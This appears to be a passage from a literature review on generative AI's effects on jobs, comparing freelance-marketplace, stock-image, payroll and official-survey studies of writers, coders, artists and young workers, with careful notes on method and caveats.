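Freelance marketplaces tend to show changes early because clients hire for one short project at a time. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also points to these markets' high turnover and light regulation.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading saw their monthly jobs fall by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%, relative to the change among freelancers in less affected occupations. By the same comparison, jobs fell by 2.1% and earnings by 5.2% in design, image editing and art after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. The average freelancer earned only about $200 a month on the platform, so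 a 5.2% loss is about $10. A strong record didn't protect freelancers from these losses, and the best may even have lost more.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counted clients' job postings and found much larger effects. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to work that depends more on manual skills. Image generators reduced postings for image creation by 17%. The Decoder reports that the study covered 1.4 million postings between July 2021 and July 2023, with postings falling by 30% for writing and 21% for software and web development.

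The two studies measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap between 2% and 21%. Many postings never lead to a hire, so clients may have stopped posting small jobs that freelancers rarely got anyway. Hui and colleagues also drew their sample from freelancers with active profiles in April 2023. Their data would miss any writer who gave up and closed their account before then, and the remaining writers would have faced less competition.

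Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid more. Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. For example, if a client who used to post nine $50 jobs and one $500 job now does the small ones with ChatGPT, the average pay per posting rises from $95 to $500, while the total available to freelancers falls from $950 to $500.

*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) notes that some earlier research found less disruption in image work than Hui and colleagues did. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a study by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand for writing and translation fell, most sharply for short jobs. In work that complements AI, such as programming machine-learning systems, demand rose for experienced freelancers and fell for beginners. The rise for experienced freelancers need not contradict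 the finding that top freelancers had no protection, because Hui and colleagues studied work that AI could do itself.

All these estimates measure how clients reacted to the tools of 2022 and 2023, which couldn't build a working website or put correct text on a poster. They are good evidence that clients substitute AI for freelancers quickly, but provide little evidence of how much freelance work AI replaces now.

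### Freelance demand in 2025 and 2026

More recent data cover better tools but have weaker comparisons. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company that employs Stevens. Among businesses that used freelance marketplaces in early 2022, the share of total spending that went to these marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. The heaviest users of freelancers spent about 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. The next-heaviest group spent 30 cents more, and Stevens thinks the true figure is somewhere between the two.

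The way Stevens chose the businesses would produce a fall even without AI. All of them were buying freelance work in both of the first two quarters of 2022, and more than half had stopped by the second quarter of 2025. If a fifth of such businesses finish their projects and stop each year for ordinary reasons, 49% will have stopped after three years. New customers would normally replace them, but the sample excludes new customers. Stevens partly deals with this by comparing heavy users with light ones, but heavy users had further to fall, and their share was already falling before ChatGPT came out. The study shows that these businesses moved money away from freelance marketplaces, but it is much weaker evidence that AI did the freelancers' work for 3 cents on the dollar.

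Upwork's own data include new customers. Chin and colleagues compared each category's share of postings in the first half of 2025 with its share in the first half of 2026:

| Category | Change in share of postings, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 |
| Video and animation | +1.38 |
| Software testing | +0.58 |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | −0.14 |
| Art and illustration | −0.14 |
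| Content writing | −0.57 |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

Art and illustration and graphic design each lost 0.14 percentage points of their share of postings in a year, but the relative loss was much larger for art and illustration. Its share fell by about 11%, to 1.10% of postings, while graphic design's fell by about 1.3%, to 10.47%.

Programming was also mixed, with web development losing nearly two points and mobile development gaining more than two. AI can write code for both, so exposure to AI alone can't explain the difference. Some clients may have wanted an app instead of a website.

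Over a longer period, from early 2023 to late 2025, categories that people used ChatGPT for more heavily tended to lose share on Upwork. Of 63 categories, 43 fitted this pattern and 20 did not. You would expect about half to fit if ChatGPT use and changes in share were unrelated, so the two seem loosely connected. Shares also don't show changes in the size of the whole market. An illustrator can get less work even in a category with a steady share if Upwork's total postings fall, as they did between early 2023 and early 2025.

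Pay has risen for some freelancers. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports Upwork's finding that freelancers who use coding skills for at least a quarter of their work earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher in AI-related postings than in other postings of the same type and month. Clients who want AI built into a product may just have bigger projects, so adding AI to a profile wouldn't necessarily let an illustrator charge 52% more. Neither figure includes freelancers who no longer find work.

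### A marketplace that let AI images in

Stock-image sites, which sell ready-made pictures, show what happens when AI and human work compete side by side. In December 2022, one of the largest sites began letting artists sell AI images if they labeled them. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares markets that allowed AI images with markets involving brand names, where the site barred them for legal reasons. The site sets the same price for every picture, so AI images couldn't win customers by being cheaper.

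*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives the newest estimates. In markets that opened to AI, total sales rose by 82% relative to markets that stayed closed to it, but sales of images made without AI fell by 28%. The number of active artists working without AI fell by 29%.

For every 100 pictures that would have sold without the new rule, about 182 sold with it, of which 72 were made without AI and 110 with AI. Only about 28 of the 110 AI sales replaced sales of human-made pictures, and the rest were additional. Buyers and the site did well, but artists who worked without AI lost more than a quarter of their sales. Counting every AI image as a lost sale for these artists would overstate their loss about fourfold, and looking only at total sales would miss it.

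The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. In the 2025 version of the study, total sales rose by only 39%, and the number of artists working without AI fell by 23%. The comparison may also exaggerate the losses. If photographers moved from the open markets to the protected ones, the method would count each move twice, as a loss in one place and a gain in the other.

AI affected some kinds of pictures less than others. Goldberg and Lam found smaller losses for human-made pictures of people, perhaps because the site requires a legal release from anyone shown. On the art site Pixiv, Kim and colleagues found that comic artists cut their uploads less than illustrators did, because a comic needs a consistent style across pictures. Newer generators are better at keeping a style consistent, so comic artists may lose this advantage.

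### Young workers in American payrolls

Most programmers and many designers are employees rather than freelancers. The best-known study of employees is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. It tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees at the same firms every month from January 2021. An August 2026 update extended the data to June.

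Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% figure covers young workers in all highly exposed occupations, including customer service, not just developers. The gap remains when the researchers exclude computer occupations and technology firms, so earlier over-hiring in the technology industry can't fully explain it.

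The researchers also tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other way. These estimates compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for firms with records since 2018:

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth at ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
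| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work, which also makes offshoring easier, explains little of it. Education explains far more. With all three adjustments, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 19 points to slightly below zero.

The education result is hard to interpret. Employers may have wanted fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, and graduates may just happen to work in exposed occupations. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favors the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

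Two other results in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, make AI a more plausible cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. But employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, particularly in the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

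Firms adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI did not leave or lose them more often than before, so layoff counts exclude most of this change, just as they exclude the hires that Snap cancelled. Base pay has hardly changed, but it doesn't include bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's income.

### Programmers and developers in official figures

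The Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate, counts computer programmers and software developers separately. According to Crane and Soto, programmers made up 0.29% of employment in 2022 and developers 1.37%. With about 158 million people employed, that is roughly 450,000 programmers and 2.2 million developers. Headlines about job losses among "programmers" may therefore refer to an occupation about a fifth the size of software development, which is the one most people have in mind.

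Crane and Soto, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, grouped both with other occupations that involve a lot of coding, such as database administrators and web developers. These coders made up 3.7% of employment in 2022, or nearly 6 million people. Their number grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT was released, and by about 1% a year from then until early 2026. In the industries that employ the most coders, coder employment had stopped growing.

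Some of that slowdown affected whole industries, not just coders. If a software company cuts a tenth of its staff because its customers have less money, you would expect it to cut about a tenth of its coders. Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had kept the same share of each industry's workforce. Measured against that number, coder employment still grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT's release. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9%, or half a million jobs, most of them new jobs that were never created.

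AI may not account for all of those jobs. The calculation removes the effect of anything that shrinks a whole industry, but it would still include coding jobs that companies moved abroad while keeping sales and support staff at home. A gap had also started to open during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released. Someone who used to write code may now have a job title that doesn't count as coding, particularly if AI agents write most of the code.

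### Studies that find little or no effect

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, studied the whole American economy in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). It found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI came into wide use. It found no sign that occupations more exposed to AI were gaining or losing jobs. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the Budget Lab's later findings were much the same.

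Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* explains that part of the Budget Lab's analysis uses a dissimilarity index. The index measures the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix of jobs. It is a sensible way to look for economy-wide upheaval, but job losses among coders would barely change it. If a tenth of all coders lost their jobs and found work in other occupations, the index would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. The Budget Lab's result is therefore compatible with a bad job market for young developers.

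Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but it did find tentative evidence that firms had slowed hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Both can be true because the official survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

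Danish research more seriously challenges the idea that AI caused the job losses among young workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in 2025 that AI had little effect on workers' pay or employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes their newer study, which also used difference-in-differences and concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason for falling early-career employment in Denmark.

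Studies of adoption can miss AI's effect on jobs, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. An employer that hasn't bought any AI may still stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon. Employment would then fall both at firms that use AI and at firms that don't, and comparing them would show no effect. Firms that adopt AI may also be growing for other reasons. But these are only possibilities, and the Danish result is a good reason not to blame AI for the full 19% in the United States.

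### Artists and designers

Surveys of artists report heavy losses, and the freelance and stock-image studies partly support them. Yet Christos Makridis, an economist at Arizona State University and Gallup, found little effect on artists' employment or wages after comparing artistic occupations by their exposure to language models. The exposure scores in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* range from about 0.70 for composers and music directors to 0.04 for dancers. Animators and special-effects artists score 0.54, and art directors about 0.50.

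From 2017 to 2024, earnings in artistic occupations more exposed to AI followed much the same path as in less exposed ones. Employment in some exposed occupations grew a little more slowly in 2023. In census data, artists in exposed occupations earned slightly more in 2023, an advantage that partly faded in 2024. Their hours also rose from 2022 onwards, so their hourly pay would have fallen if hours grew by a larger percentage than earnings.

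Several things allow these results to be true at the same time as real losses among freelancers:

- **Self-employment.** The Bureau of Labor Statistics wage data cover only people on a payroll. An illustrator who loses half their commissions isn't in them. The census data do include freelancers, which is why Makridis prefers them.
- **Averages.** Suppose an occupation has 90 employees who earn $60,000 and 10 freelancers who earn $30,000. If the employees' pay rises by 2% and the freelancers' income falls by 20%, average earnings still go up by 0.8%.
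- **People who leave.** An illustrator who takes an office job no longer counts as an illustrator, so their loss doesn't reduce the average for those who stay.
- **Timing.** The data end in 2024, before the current image generators and before agents could build an editable slide deck.

Another problem is that the exposure scores measure exposure to language models, which work with text. Crane and Soto note that the AI model behind these ratings learned from data that ended in September 2021, before the major image generators came out. The scores put composers far above dancers, which is reasonable for some purposes, but they may not identify the illustrators whom Midjourney affects most. If the scores put some of these illustrators in the less exposed group, their losses would make the two groups look more alike.

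The estimates are also imprecise. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* quotes Makridis as saying that the standard errors were high, so the data can't rule out a moderate loss or gain in artists' earnings. But the data make it unlikely that AI had caused a general collapse in those earnings by 2024.

### Which results agree

Many of the apparent contradictions disappear when the studies cover the same kind of worker, the same years and the same outcome.

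| Workers and outcome | Period | Do the studies agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers and image makers: demand for their work | 2022 to 2023 | Mostly. Hui and colleagues and Demirci and colleagues both find a fall, though of very different sizes |
| All American workers: employment | 2022 to 2026 | Yes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Yale Budget Lab find no widespread loss |
| Young people in exposed jobs: hiring | 2022 to 2026 | On the slowdown, yes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Anthropic both see one in the United States, but the Danish research disputes that AI is the main cause |
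| Employees and artists: pay | Up to 2024 for artists, 2026 for employees | Yes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Makridis find no clear fall |
| Artists who sell without AI: sales of stock images | From December 2022 | Only Goldberg and Lam measure this, and they find a large fall |

Freelance coding postings fell by 21% in eight months, while the number of employed coders kept growing. This may be because a posting is often for one small task, such as a script or a repair to a web page, which a client can give to ChatGPT instead. An employed developer's job includes many tasks, so a company can more easily skip the next hire than do without the developer it has. This fits the slower growth in coder employment and the gap among young workers.

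The evidence on freelancers is now the most out of date. The studies with a proper comparison group stop in 2023, and Upwork's 2026 figures show only each category's share of postings. Extending the study by Demirci and colleagues to postings up to 2026 would show whether the fall in coding and image work continued once agents could deliver finished pages and editable designs.
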